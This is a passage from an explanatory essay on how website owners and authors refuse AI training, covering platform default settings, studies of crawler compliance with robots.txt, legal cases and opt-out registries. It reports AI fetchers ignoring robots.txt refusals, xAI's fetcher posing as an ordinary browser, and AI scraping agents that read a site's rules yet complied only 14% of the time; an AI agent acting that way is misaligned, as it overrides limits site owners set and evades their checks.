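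Most of the Czech and Slovak refusals came from Shoptet, a company that hosts online shops. Its help pages describe settings for search, AI answers and AI training, and the training setting is "disallow" by default. Lawenda opened a trial shop in November and found "disallow" already selected. Old copies of 25 shops' files show that the line refusing AI training appeared in 23 of them between mid-August and mid-September 2026, which suggests that Shoptet added it for all its customers at about the same time. Without Shoptet's template, the Czech refusal rate would fall from 3.82% to 0.84%.

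The starting position of the setting made an enormous difference across vendors:

| Vendor | What the owner has to do to refuse | Share of the vendor's sites that refuse |
|---|---|---|
| IdoSell, a Polish shop platform | Nothing | 95.2% |
| Shoptet, a Czech shop platform | Nothing | 60.3% to 67.0% in its three main countries |
| Cloudflare's managed robots.txt | Switch it on | 0.32% to 2.09%, depending on the country |
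| Squarespace, a website builder | Switch it on | 0.19% |

The comparison is observational, and shopkeepers on IdoSell may differ from people who build a site with Squarespace. The Shoptet line was only about two months old, so its customers had little time to notice and change it. About a third or more of Shoptet's shops had no line, and it is unclear whether their owners had cleared the setting. Still, owners' opinions would have to differ very widely between vendors to explain the gap between 0.19% and 95.2%.

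Lawenda's starting list also understates how many sites opt out, because Common Crawl can't record sites that block its crawler. To measure the effect, he drew 10,000 domains at random from Slovakia's official register. Of the 7,787 he could reach, 4.30% opted out, compared with 2.94% of the Slovak sites on Common Crawl's list, so the list had missed about a third of the refusals. Most of the difference came from sites that block Common Crawl.

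Site owners also accounted for a larger share of opt-outs in the random sample, where vendor defaults produced 30% and files that Lawenda classed as individual produced 47%. The 47% probably overstates the share that owners wrote themselves, since 43% of the individual files he checked on the main lists looked machine-generated. Given the random sample's results, the shares of 71% and 78% are likely too high for the Slovak and Czech webs as a whole, though a few companies' settings still decide many refusals.

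Sites on a widely used ranking of the most visited domains opted out 3.6 to 13 times as often as other sites in the same country. Of the 131 German sites in the world's top 10,000, 31% refused. Larger sites may opt out more because they have lawyers and technical staff, or because their content is worth more to developers, but Lawenda's data aren't enough to tell which.

### What silence and refusal are evidence of

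Lawenda's results make the low number of refusals weak evidence of consent, though defenders of training sometimes point out that anyone can edit a text file. Suppose 20 of 100 site owners would refuse training if someone explained it and asked them, but only 2 of those 20 find and use the switch on a platform where refusal is off by default. Of the 98 owners who do nothing, 18 would have refused, or about 18%. That is close to the 20% a developer would have estimated before looking at the sites, so a developer learns almost nothing from the owners' silence.

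The same arithmetic counts against treating a default refusal as the owner's decision. If the same 100 owners used a platform that refuses for them, 95 would leave the setting alone. If all 20 who object are among those 95, they make up 21% of the sites that refuse. If 70 owners objected instead of 20, objectors would make up 69% of the silent owners on the first platform and 74% of the refusing sites on the second. In each case, the signal depends mainly on the vendor's setting and barely on the owner's opinion.

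Longpre and colleagues, whose audit showed that restrictions were rare before 2023, explicitly decline to treat a missing restriction as consent. Few of the German users in noyb's survey wanted Meta to train on their data, yet just 0.70% of German sites refuse training. People who run websites may feel differently from Instagram users, but agreement seems unlikely to be why most of the other 99.3% of sites don't refuse.

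Some silence is probably deliberate. A startup that has never blocked a crawler may want every chatbot to have information about its product. Sites that name AI crawlers in their files without refusing training are better evidence of agreement. In Mehri and colleagues' sample, 102 sites named at least one AI crawler, and at least 84 of them let all the training crawlers fetch their main pages. In some cases, though, the names may have come from a template.

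Consent requires some sign of agreement. If a developer learns that a shop's refusal came from Shoptet and that the owner never saw the setting, the developer has reason to doubt that the owner objects, but still doesn't know that the owner agrees. The same is true of any site that states no preference. Courts have not settled whether such a default counts as a valid reservation under EU copyright law.

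Lawenda suggests that platforms could tell owners about a default refusal and how to change it, ask them when they sign up, or set nothing and leave owners to act. Since July 2025, Cloudflare has asked the owners of new domains whether to block AI crawlers. Asking gives much better evidence of what owners want than a default in either direction, and it takes them a few seconds, so platforms that deal with owners directly have little reason not to ask. A platform that doesn't ask should probably refuse by default if most of its customers would refuse, but Lawenda's files can't show whether they would.

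### Speaking for authors and subjects

A site operator who chooses carefully among the options may still have no claim to the text. Lawenda calls a signal that a platform sets for its users "delegated consent", which describes the shopkeeper's situation on Shoptet well. The sister on the forum is in a worse position, because a shopkeeper can change the setting, while she can only ask the company to change it for everyone.

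The largest sources that Longpre and colleagues examined carried much more user-written content than ordinary sites, and forums and social media were among the sites that refused AI training most often. Site operators therefore make many of the most consequential refusals on behalf of users who wrote the text without pay and may disagree with the decision.

The terms that cover an image can be even further removed from its owner's wishes. Almost half of the images from DataComp's 50 largest domains were on services that host or deliver files for other websites, including Amazon's. Lee and Hong point out that Amazon's terms can't reflect what the photographer wants, or even what the operator of the website displaying the photograph wants. DataComp lists a link to each image but not the page where it appeared, so the dataset's users can't look up that page's terms.

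The newer tools would let an operator relay other people's choices. The forum could add a box to its posting form and refuse training only for the posts whose authors tick it. Listing each post in robots.txt wouldn't work for long, because crawlers may stop reading the file after 500 kibibytes, or roughly 10,000 lines of 50 characters. But the IETF's draft lets a server send the preference with each page, and Microsoft will accept a tag on a single page, so the forum could mark any number of posts.

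Besides offering a tick box, the forum would have to let the brother object to a page about himself, check that he is the man it describes, and choose between him and his sister if she wants the post to remain available. That choice would not cover copies of the post elsewhere, because the rules apply only to the forum's own addresses.

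## Whether crawlers obey the refusals

Web servers usually log the time and page of every request, along with the visitor's network address and the name the visitor gave. Researchers have used these logs to check whether crawlers stay out of pages that robots.txt disallows for them.

### Three files on a university website

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers Selectively Respect robots.txt Directives*, studied the server logs of 36 websites at one university. On one site they tested three increasingly strict robots.txt files. The first set a crawl delay (a wait between requests), the second disallowed some pages, and the third disallowed the whole site.

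They gave each bot a compliance ratio, the share of its requests that followed the rule. Under a total ban, the only request a bot may make is for robots.txt itself, so the ratio is:

compliance = requests for robots.txt ÷ all requests

A crawler that reads the file, finds the ban and leaves scores 1 ÷ 1 = 1.00. A crawler that reads the file twice and then copies 38 pages scores 2 ÷ 40 = 0.05.

Bots' average compliance was 0.62 for the crawl delay but only 0.26 for the total ban. Among AI crawlers, OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot scored 1.00 under the ban. PerplexityBot, which serves an AI search engine, scored 0.20, and Bytespider, which belongs to TikTok's owner ByteDance, scored 0.03.

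The average of 0.26 covers every kind of bot, so it is weak evidence about AI developers in particular. Tools that check how well a site ranks in search results obeyed most often, search engine crawlers were among those that obeyed least, and AI bots fell in between. Kim and colleagues also found that AI search crawlers rarely requested robots.txt on sites where the file did not change.

The ratio is also hard to interpret unless it is close to 0 or 1. A crawler that reads robots.txt once and takes 20 pages scores 0.05, but it would score 0.50 if it read the file before each page.

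The logs come from one university in early 2025, and the bot names in them are self-reported. Anyone can write a scraper that calls itself GPTBot, and Kim and colleagues attribute some violations recorded under the names of usually obedient bots to impostors. Scrapers that pose as ordinary browsers don't appear under any bot's name.

### Two test websites

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, set up two small websites. One site's robots.txt file barred all crawlers with an asterisk, and the other's barred AI crawlers by name. They linked to both sites from their own web pages and waited from September 2024 to March 2025. Nine AI crawlers visited unprompted, and seven of them obeyed. Bytespider read the file and ignored it. ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages for people using ChatGPT, visited once without reading the file.

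| Crawler | Liu and colleagues' two sites | Kim and colleagues' score under a total ban |
|---|---|---|
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | Obeyed | 1.00 |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | Obeyed | 1.00 |
| Applebot (Apple) | Obeyed | 0.04 |
| PerplexityBot (Perplexity) | Did not visit | 0.20 |
| Bytespider (ByteDance) | Read the file and ignored it | 0.03 |

Most crawlers obeyed in one study and most bots disobeyed in the other, mainly because the studies counted different bots. Both found that GPTBot and ClaudeBot obeyed and Bytespider did not. Their results conflict only over Applebot.

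Impostors could explain Applebot's score. Suppose the real Applebot requested robots.txt ten times and took nothing, while scrapers using its name copied 240 pages. The score would be 10 ÷ 250 = 0.04. Liu and colleagues were better protected against this because they compared visitors' network addresses with the lists that companies publish, or with addresses that others had linked to the crawler. Another possible explanation is that a crawler that had saved the university site's earlier rules might have kept following them for a while after the file changed, whereas Liu and colleagues' files stayed the same throughout. A new site with a few pages also gives a crawler less reason to break the rules than an established university site does.

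Both studies suggest that the training crawlers of the largest American AI companies obeyed robots.txt in 2024 and 2025, at least when those crawlers used their real names.

### What artists expected

Liu and colleagues also surveyed 203 artists, most of them professionals. More than 97% would want a tool that blocked AI crawlers from their sites, but 59% had never heard of robots.txt. After reading a short explanation, 75% of that group said they would probably use it, though 77% doubted that AI companies would respect it. On the test sites, the big companies' training crawlers mostly did obey robots.txt.

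Many of the artists could not have used robots.txt. Of the 38 who had their own website and already knew about the file, 27 had not used it, most often because they didn't know how, and nine had no control over its contents. Liu and colleagues also examined the websites of 1,182 artists listed by two American associations. More than 78% used one of eight hosting companies, and of these, only Wix's paid version let users edit the file. None of the Wix customers in the sample had edited it. Squarespace has a simple switch for refusing AI crawlers, and 49 of the 293 artists who used Squarespace (17%) had turned it on.

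That is far above the 0.19% that Lawenda found among Squarespace sites in five European countries, so artists seem to object more than other site owners. But it is far below the 75% who said they would probably refuse. The survey probably attracted artists who already worried about AI, because it reached them through their own networks, but many artists who would refuse evidently have not done so.

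### Chatbots that fetch pages for their users

The bots that fetch pages to answer a user's question obey robots.txt less often than training crawlers do. In November 2024, Liu and colleagues asked chatbots to open their two test sites. The assistants built into ChatGPT and Meta's products read the file and stayed out. The researchers also tested 23 fetchers that other companies run to supply web pages to apps in ChatGPT's store. Only one obeyed the file. Twenty never requested it, one usually didn't, and one tried to read it but had a bug.

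ChatGPT's compliance with robots.txt did not last. Cui, Zha and colleagues found in *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance* that ChatGPT-User opened pages that robots.txt had closed to it on a server they ran. At the time, OpenAI promised in its documentation that this bot would comply. PPC Land reports that OpenAI now says users initiate these visits and robots.txt rules "may not apply". Perplexity takes the same position on its equivalent bot, while Anthropic says that all three of its bots respect the file.

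The most recent test supports those statements. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) put questions about their own test pages to AI services between September and November 2026. Anthropic's fetcher had requested robots.txt within the hour before 99.9% of its page requests. Chen and colleagues saw no such request from ChatGPT-User, and none that they could link to the fetcher of xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot. They conclude that OpenAI and xAI do not honour the file. But the test sites' robots.txt allowed all crawlers, so the test could show only whether the fetchers requested the file, not whether they would obey a refusal. A fetcher that never requests the file could obey a refusal only if its company had learned of it in another way.

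*ScrapeBench* (2026) tested AI agents on collecting data from websites and found that agents that checked a site's rules more often did not comply with them more often. The agent built on OpenAI's GPT opened robots.txt every time and the terms of service 83% of the time, but complied in only 14% of cases.

OpenAI's position on user requests is reasonable up to a point. Browsers aren't expected to read robots.txt before opening a page a user clicks on, and the standard for the file covers automated crawlers but doesn't mention visits triggered by users. But a browser shows one reader the page as its author published it. Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI store pages fetched for one user and use the stored copies to answer other users' questions, which is closer to what a search engine does.

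These visits matter less for training. Liu and colleagues report that OpenAI says it doesn't train directly on pages its assistant fetches, but they point out that text from those pages could still enter training data if a company trains on its users' conversations.

### Logs from companies that sell protection

Firms that handle traffic for many websites have much larger logs than any university. TollBit, a start-up that tracks AI bots on publishers' sites, regularly reports on those that ignore robots.txt. By its count, 15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached addresses that robots.txt had closed to them in the first half of 2026, according to PPC Land. ChatGPT's fetcher entered closed pages on more sites than any other bot in TollBit's data, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot*.

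More sites bar ChatGPT's fetcher than any other, so it has the most chances to break the rule. Suppose 1,000 sites bar one bot, which enters 100 of them, and 50 sites bar another, which enters 25. The first bot has entered four times as many closed sites, but the second breaks the rule at five times the rate. PPC Land similarly notes that new bots may have low counts simply because few site operators have heard of them.

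TollBit also has a commercial interest in the result. It arranges paid licences between publishers and AI companies, and publishers have more reason to buy its services if robots.txt doesn't work. Slashdot's *Multiple AI Companies Ignore Robots.Txt Files, Scrape Web Content, Says Licensing Firm* noted this business in 2024, when the start-up warned publishers that several AI companies were ignoring their robots.txt files.

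Cloudflare is in a similar position because it sells tools that block bots and is testing a system that charges bots for each page. In August 2025 it accused Perplexity of using undisclosed names and changing networks to visit sites that had barred its declared crawler. Perplexity disputed this. *terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026) recounts the episode and notes that Cloudflare sells the remedy for a problem it also measures, though the article itself proposes a rival system.

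These interests don't make the figures false, and the findings about ChatGPT's fetcher match what Chen et al. and Cui et al. saw on their own servers. But outsiders can't inspect the logs or see how the firms identify AI bots. An independent measurement on an ordinary news site would be more useful than another vendor report.

### How refused text still reaches developers

Even if every declared training crawler obeyed, developers could still obtain text from sites that refuse. Some bots hide their names, so a rule against them has no effect. Chen and colleagues found that xAI's fetcher presents itself as an ordinary browser and sends a median of six requests per question. Its requests come from addresses on more than a thousand networks. Of 100 requests they checked by hand, only 38 came from hosting companies, so blocking data centres would miss most of them. The fetcher looks up answers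 and may have nothing to do with training, but a training crawler could hide in the same way.

An operator who suspects that unnamed bots are visiting can only bar every bot, including search engine crawlers. *The Liabilities of Robots.txt* (2025) found 71 domains in its sample that block all robots.

Developers can also buy text from companies that scrape for others. *Putting GenAI on Notice* (2025) points out that robots.txt stops only direct scraping. If the forum bars GPTBot but doesn't know about a data seller's crawler, the seller can copy the sister's post without breaking any rule in the file and sell it to OpenAI or anyone else.

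Common Crawl is the best-known route of this kind, although it gives its archive away and obeys robots.txt. Cui and colleagues examined 582,281 robots.txt files and found 5,880 conflicts between the rules for AI companies' own bots and the rules for Common Crawl's. For example, a site might bar GPTBot but leave Common Crawl's bot free to collect the same pages for every developer. Some operators may want that, since academics also use the archive, but many probably don't know that AI developers use it. Cui and colleagues also found that FineWeb, the dataset built from Common Crawl, contains text from sites that explicitly restrict AI training.

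Search engines also provide a way around a refusal, at least for chatbot answers. For *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 20 websites that showed each visiting scraper slightly different facts. One scraper might read that Alice came from New York and another that she came from Los Angeles. They then asked 18 chatbots about Alice. If a chatbot repeatedly gave the version that only one scraper had received, its answers almost certainly drew on that scraper's copy.

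Many chatbots repeated facts that Seiden and colleagues had shown only to search engines' crawlers. Once a search engine had indexed a page, barring AI bots in robots.txt or taking the site offline did little to keep its content out of the chatbots' answers. A site that wants to appear in search results therefore can't rely on robots.txt to keep chatbots from using its text. The experiment didn't test whether any company trains on text from search indexes.

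An operator also can't take back older copies. Luo's *Somesite I Used to Crawl* lists this gap as "No Take-Backs". Developers who train on archived copies of the sister's post haven't sent a crawler to the forum, so they haven't disobeyed its file.

Other websites may also have republished the post, and each operator decides separately whether to block GPTBot. AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption &amp; AI Crawler Blocking Index* (2026) reports that, among the 6,368 most popular sites whose robots.txt AnswerIndex could read, 16.8% bar GPTBot. If three such sites carry the post and decide independently, the chance that all three bar GPTBot is about 0.5% (0.168³). The chance that at least one allows it is therefore over 99%, even though GPTBot obeys every robots.txt it reads.

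### Whether a refusal is legally binding

The technical standard for robots.txt is not written to bind anyone. Mehri and colleagues quote its statement that the rules "are not a form of access authorization". In the EU, however, copyright law gives a valid refusal legal force.

American law has no equivalent, so publishers have tried to fit robots.txt into older laws. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing a technical measure that effectively controls access to a work. The publisher Ziff Davis argued that OpenAI did this by ignoring its robots.txt files. In December 2025, a federal judge in New York rejected the claim and compared the file to a "keep off the grass" sign, which, unlike a password, doesn't physically stop anyone. This was one trial judge's decision, and it did not settle whether the copying itself infringed copyright.

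Computer crime law hasn't helped much either. In 2022 a federal appeals court considered a dispute between LinkedIn and hiQ, a company that scraped LinkedIn members' public profiles. The court held that scraping pages open to everyone probably doesn't count as access "without authorization" under the main federal hacking statute.

Terms of service are potentially stronger, since breaking a contract has legal consequences. But a contract requires agreement, and a crawler can copy a public page without accepting any terms. LinkedIn eventually won a ruling that hiQ had breached its user agreement, which hiQ had accepted. In January 2024, Meta lost a similar case against Bright Data, a company that sells scraped data. The judge found that Meta's terms covered people using their accounts and did not prohibit scraping public pages while logged out.

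A few months later William Alsup, the judge who later found Anthropic's training to be fair use, dismissed a suit that X had brought against Bright Data. He held that federal copyright law overrode X's contract claims. X's users owned the rights in their posts, and X could not use its terms to create a private copyright system over other people's writing. The forum company might have a contract with the scraper, but it would face the same objection if it sued over the sister's post, because she owns the copyright. She has no contract with the scraper herself.

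Defenders of scraping argue, with good reason, that if an operator could make any condition binding by posting it on a page, large platforms could decide who may study, index or archive much of what the public has written. Small publishers can reply that, without some binding rule, companies that ignore refusals gain an advantage over those that obey. A law could meet both concerns by making refusals binding only for commercial training, not for research or archiving.

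### Blocking crawlers at the server

A website operator can configure the server to block particular bots without relying on their cooperation. A blocked bot receives an error message or a test that only a human should pass. Liu and colleagues looked for such blocking by visiting the 10,000 most popular websites, first under an ordinary browser's name and then under the names of two Anthropic crawlers. At least 14% of the sites blocked the crawlers, and only 2% of those sites also named them in robots.txt.

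Anyone who reads only robots.txt will therefore miss most of these refusals. Some sites refuse to serve the robots.txt file itself, and AnswerIndex found 715 of them in the top 10,000. Under the technical standard, a crawler that gets this kind of error may treat the site as having no rules. AnswerIndex had first counted these sites as refusing every bot, and correcting that cut its figure for sites blocking GPTBot from 25.2% to 16.8%. A developer that follows the standard could decide that such a site has not refused anything, and use a copy from elsewhere.

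Cloudflare lets site owners block AI bots with a single click. When Liu and colleagues tested the option, it stopped 17 bots, but Cloudflare did not publish the list, so customers couldn't tell which ones. Only 5.7% of the 1,875 popular Cloudflare sites whose setting they could determine had turned it on. That may change quickly. According to Chowdhury, Cloudflare planned to block training crawlers by default on pages with advertising, for every domain that joined from 15 September 2026, and more than a fifth of the web uses its network. Because the block would apply unless owners opted out, it raises the same doubt as Shoptet's default about whose decision it is.

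A site that blocks Googlebot also disappears from Google's search results, so an operator who wants to refuse only training has to rely on Google to honour the robots.txt rule for Google-Extended.

A new standard, Web Bot Auth, would let crawlers sign their requests with a secret key, so that a site could check that a visitor calling itself GPTBot comes from OpenAI. An IETF working group adopted a draft in September 2026. Signatures would expose most impostors and could explain results like Applebot's low score, but, as Chowdhury acknowledges, no one can force a scraper to sign. A site that blocked all unsigned requests would also block its human readers.

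The surest way to protect the forum is to put its stories behind a login. That would give the company a real barrier, and probably a contract with anyone who got past it. But a woman searching for advice about her brother would no longer find the stories.

### What outsiders can check

Suppose the forum's operator does everything right, and the logs show that GPTBot fetched robots.txt and nothing else. That is good evidence that GPTBot obeyed, provided the IP address belongs to OpenAI. But OpenAI could still have got the stories from an archive, a data seller or another website. When a crawler does collect a page, that is weak evidence of training, because the developer may have filtered the page out or used it only for search. Chowdhury's proposed system would give both sides a signed receipt for each page, but he concedes that a receipt can't show what happened to the text afterwards.

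The other approach is to test the model itself. Cui and colleagues took 2,622 sentences from websites in nine categories and tested whether models could reproduce them from memory. Commercial models had memorised 382 sentences (15%) and open models 93 (4%). Some of the memorised sentences came from American news sites that bar AI companies' bots, including al.com and pennlive.com.

Cui and colleagues treat this as a sign that models learned from text that publishers had refused to provide. The test is good evidence that the sentences were in the training data, but it can't show how they got there. A developer may have collected them before the publisher refused, taken them from a site that had copied the article, or got them from licensed data. A model's failure to repeat a sentence also doesn't show that the sentence was absent, because models memorise only a small part of what they learn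 from. A model could have been pretrained on the sister's post even if no one could recover a phrase of it.

Seiden and colleagues' method of planting different facts for each visitor avoids some of this ambiguity, because it links an answer to a particular visit. It could detect training only if the model memorized the planted fact, which is unlikely for a fact that appears once on an obscure website. An operator could improve the odds by repeating the fact across thousands of pages, but developers' filters remove repetitive text.

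The developer's own records could show where a page came from and whether a refusal applied at the time. Courts can order companies to produce such records in a lawsuit, and the European Commission can request them from developers under the AI Act. The forum's operator, the sister and her brother have no comparable right.

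## Registries where authors can opt out of training

A registry lets an author refuse training on a particular work wherever it appears, while robots.txt lets a site operator refuse it for a website. The author enters a photograph, song or article in a shared database, and developers remove the listed works from their data before training. In principle this would help the sister, who can't edit the forum's robots.txt, and it could cover copies of her post on sites she has never heard of.

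### How a registry works

The start-up Spawning built the best-known opt-out registry for AI training, mainly for images. Spawning's *Opt-outs that Work in the World of AI Data Scraping* explains why image makers need one. As with DataComp, a developer who uses LAION-5B gets only links and captions, and would usually download the images without reading the sites' robots.txt files. Most developers reuse such a dataset, so they need to check for opt-outs each time they download the images. Checking each time also lets an author change her mind between training runs.

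To register a work, an author shows that she is entitled to decide whether it can be used for training. The registry gives the work an identifier, and she records her refusal. The developer then computes or looks up the same kind of identifier for every item in its data and drops the items that match a refused work.

Proving ownership of a registered work is difficult. Bitkom's *TDM opt-out solutions* (2026), a position paper from a German association of more than 2,300 digital companies, objects that Spawning's registry has no robust check of identity or ownership, so anyone could register someone else's work. Digital signatures identify the signer but don't prove ownership. An EU registry now under discussion would not settle ownership either, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI opt-out registry for content creators backed in new study*.

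Mistakes in an opt-out registry do fairly little harm. If a stranger registers someone's soup recipe, developers lose one recipe, whereas a false claim in a payment system would send money to the wrong person. Bulk registration is more dangerous because an activist could register all of Wikipedia, whose authors have deliberately allowed reuse. A registry therefore needs at least a way to challenge entries.

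### How each identifier breaks

Spawning identifies a work by its web address. A registry could instead use a file hash, a short code computed from a file's exact contents. The hash changes completely if anyone alters a single pixel. A content fingerprint is computed from what the work looks, sounds or reads like, so similar files get similar codes. A feasibility study for the European Commission, published in July 2026, favours a fingerprint called the International Standard Content Code (ISCC). According to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *TDM registry*, an ISCC combines several codes, including one for the content and one for the file's integrity, and can match a work after compression, cropping or minor edits.

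| What happens to a registered photograph | Web address | File hash | Content fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone posts the identical file on another site | Missed | Matched | Matched |
| Another site compresses it or changes its format | Missed | Missed | Usually matched |
| Someone crops it and reposts it | Missed | Missed | Matched if the crop is small |
| It appears inside a collage or a screenshot | Missed | Missed | Usually missed |
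| The site puts a different picture at the same address | Wrongly removed | Not removed | Not removed |

Spawning acknowledges that an author who opts out by URL must register each copy separately, and that the content at a URL may later change. An author could instead embed her opt-out in the file, but Spawning's *One Size Does Not Fit All* notes that X and Pinterest remove such data from uploads.

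Fingerprints are the best of the three, but people disagree about how well they work. Ed Newton-Rex, a composer who left the AI company Stability AI in 2023 over its use of copyrighted work without permission, argues that automatic recognition can't reliably find works whose authors have opted out. *The insurmountable problems with generative AI opt-outs* (Newton-Rex, 2024) lists the cases it would miss: modified versions, bootleg concert recordings, screenshots of text, the lyrics within a song and the dialogue within a film. The narrower claim in the Commission's study is that a fingerprint survives renaming, conversion and near-identical copying. Both claims are probably right, since a resaved photograph is much easier to recognize than a melody in someone else's recording.

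Text is hard to fingerprint for a different reason. Suppose the sister registers her post and an advice columnist quotes two of its paragraphs in a long article. The article's fingerprint will not resemble the post's. A registry could fingerprint every paragraph separately, but then stock phrases and famous quotations would match thousands of unrelated pages.

A registry that tolerates small differences will also produce false matches, and Bitkom warns that even modest error rates would be enormous at web scale. The number of false matches grows with the size of the registry, because a developer compares each document with every entry. Olmo 3's data contained 9.7 billion documents after its developers removed copies. If they checked these against a registry of 80 million works, and unrelated items matched by accident once in a billion comparisons, they would wrongly remove nearly 8% of the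 documents. At once in a trillion, they would lose about 780,000 documents, too few for a developer to notice. Bitkom's objection is therefore serious only for crude fingerprints.

Its complaint that looking up each item would be too slow is less convincing, at least for exact identifiers. Eighty million 32-byte codes take up 2.6 gigabytes, which fits in a laptop's memory. At a million lookups a second, a developer with its own copy of the list could check all 9.7 billion documents in under three hours. Searching for similar items takes far more computing.

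### The chance that every copy is removed

Suppose a photograph has ten copies online, and the registry matches each one 90% of the time. If the matches are independent, the chance that the developer removes all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. On average, one copy stays in the training data. For a match rate *m* and *n* copies, the chance of complete removal is *m*ⁿ.

| Match rate for each copy | 1 copy | 10 copies | 100 copies |
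|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

It is pessimistic to assume that the registry catches each copy independently. If all ten copies come from the same slightly compressed file, the registry will tend to catch all of them or none, and the chance of complete removal could be as high as 90%. Removing nine of the ten copies also helps, because models are more likely to memorise what appears many times in their data. But if one copy remains, developers have still used a picture that the photographer asked them not to use.

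These figures apply only to works on the list and developers who consult it. If one in five photographers who object registers, half of developers check the list, and the chance of matching every copy of a photograph is 35%, then the chance that a developer removes every copy of an objector's photograph is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.35, or 3.5%. Perfect matching would raise that to only 10%. With the match rate still at 90%, persuading four in five objectors to register would raise it to 14%, and having every developer check as well would double that to 28%. Better fingerprints help popular photographs most, but in this example increasing registration and compliance makes a bigger difference.

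### What happened to the registries

Spawning's Do Not Train registry had the most entries. In March 2023 Spawning announced opt-outs for about 80 million images in LAION-5B, only 1.4% of the dataset, and Stability AI promised to leave them out of Stable Diffusion 3. Only about 40,000 of the opt-outs came from individuals using Spawning's search site, according to Open Future's *Spawning.ai announces to have collected opt-out requests for 80 million artworks* (2023). The rest came through partnerships with platforms such as ArtStation and large rightholders such as Shutterstock, so it is unclear whose choice they reflect, as with a website builder's default setting.

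Open Future (2026) told the European Commission that by January 2026 the registry no longer seemed to have an active maintainer, and that Spawning's tools for it had disappeared from public view. Bitkom also cites reports of downtime. An author who registered in 2023 may believe she is still opted out, although new developers may have no working way to find her entry. A robots.txt file, by contrast, stays in place as long as the website does.

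BigCode, an open research project led by the AI company Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow, ran a smaller process for source code. Its "Am I in The Stack" page tells programmers whether its dataset, The Stack, contains code from their accounts on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. They can request its removal through the same GitHub account, which shows that they control the account. Before training its StarCoder2 models, BigCode set a deadline of 20 November 2023 for these requests. According to the project's technical report, it removed 1,561 code repositories belonging to 91 users and organisations, out of about 104 million that it had collected.

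Few projects have come closer than BigCode to meeting the six conditions. Programmers could look themselves up, refusing was free, and outsiders could inspect the published dataset to see whether BigCode had complied. Yet hardly anyone refused. Many programmers had published their code under licences that allow almost any reuse, so some of those who didn't refuse probably agreed. Others will never have heard of the opt-out page. Removing an account's repositories also doesn't remove copies of its code from other people's repositories.

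In 2023 OpenAI offered its own opt-out form, on which artists had to upload and describe every image they wanted excluded from training. TechYes' *OpenAI won’t say how many artists have opted out of training AI* (2023) cites a Bloomberg report that the process felt "like a charade" and would take months. In May 2024 OpenAI announced Media Manager, a tool that would recognise creators' works and let them specify how OpenAI could use them. OpenAI aimed to have it ready by 2025 but missed that date. Even if it had worked well, Media Manager would have covered only OpenAI, and Spawning warned that authors could not keep up if each developer ran its own scheme.

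The Human Consent Foundation, formerly RSL Media, runs a newer registry with better-known backers, including Meryl Streep, Tom Hanks and the talent agency CAA. According to the foundation's *Protect Human Creativity*, people verify their identity and mark their work, voice or likeness as allowed, allowed with terms, or prohibited. Because the registry covers identity as well as works, someone like the brother could use it, though a rule about his likeness wouldn't obviously apply to a story about his drinking. The foundation says that AI systems check the registry before using protected rights, but its home page gives no sign-up figures and names no AI developer among its supporters.

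### The European Union's plan

The EU's plan would tie a registry to a legal right to refuse. The European Parliament passed a resolution on copyright and AI in March 2026 by 460 votes to 71, according to ITIF's *Comments to European Commission Regarding the Copyright Environment in Europe* (2026). The text put forward by its legal affairs committee, the European Parliament's *Report on copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), proposes that the EU's intellectual property office, the EUIPO, manage a list of exclusions, and that no new mechanism override refusals people have already made.

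The Commission's study came out four months later. Preiss (2026) reports in *EU study backs copyright registry pilot for AI training opt-outs* that the study found a registry feasible and proposed starting with a pilot, in which a central search tool would link to the industry or national bodies that handle registrations. A separate study for the EUIPO also proposed connecting existing databases instead of replacing them.

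CommonsDB, which the Commission funds, is the closest thing to a working prototype. Keller and Posth (2026), in *From a Registry to a Registry Ecosystem*, report that it holds over 6.6 million declarations and uses the ISCC. They take this as proof that such registries work at scale, and want the EUIPO to certify many linked registries. However, Keller's organisation leads CommonsDB, and Posth's company, Liccium, is a partner in it. The declarations also cover works that anyone may already use, so nobody has a financial reason to make false declarations or ignore them.

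In *EU Commission publishes feasibility study on TDM right reservation registry*, STM, a trade body for academic publishers, objects that a registry would cost a lot to build and maintain without ensuring that AI companies comply. The EU could make them comply, since its AI Act already requires developers to identify and respect valid reservations.

Requiring authors to register would be harder, because the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, bars countries from making foreign authors' protection depend on formalities such as registration. The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* (2026) describes the registry as a "complementary means" of refusing training and says that it must not get round the convention. A developer would therefore still have to look for refusals elsewhere, and could not treat a work's absence from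 the registry as permission.

### A deletion registry with legal force

California has a registry backed by law, though it covers personal data, not copyright. Under the state's Delete Act of 2023, its privacy agency runs a free platform where residents can use a single request to tell every registered data broker to delete their information. Data brokers are companies that sell information about people with whom they have no direct relationship. The platform opened in January 2026, and more than 100,000 people signed up within weeks. Since August, brokers have had to collect the requests at least every 45 days and delete matching records, or face fines of $200 per request for each day they delay.

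A broker that ignored 100,000 requests for one day would owe $20 million in fines. Before the duty to delete took effect, the agency had fined several brokers, usually tens of thousands of dollars each, for failing to register with the state. Spawning had no comparable power over a developer that ignored its list.

California also solved the matching problem more easily, because brokers' records contain names, email addresses and telephone numbers. The platform can give brokers scrambled versions of these details to compare with their own. A web page about a man's relapse has no such fields. The platform would probably not help the brother even in California, because an AI developer that doesn't sell personal data isn't a data broker, and the law exempts much publicly available information. But a state can clearly make companies check a common list if it knows who they are and can fine them.

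More than 100,000 sign-ups is a lot for a government privacy form, but California has about 39 million people. If the law had treated everyone who did not sign up as agreeing to the sale of their data, companies could have used the platform as an excuse to sell the data of nearly all Californians.

### Who should have to act

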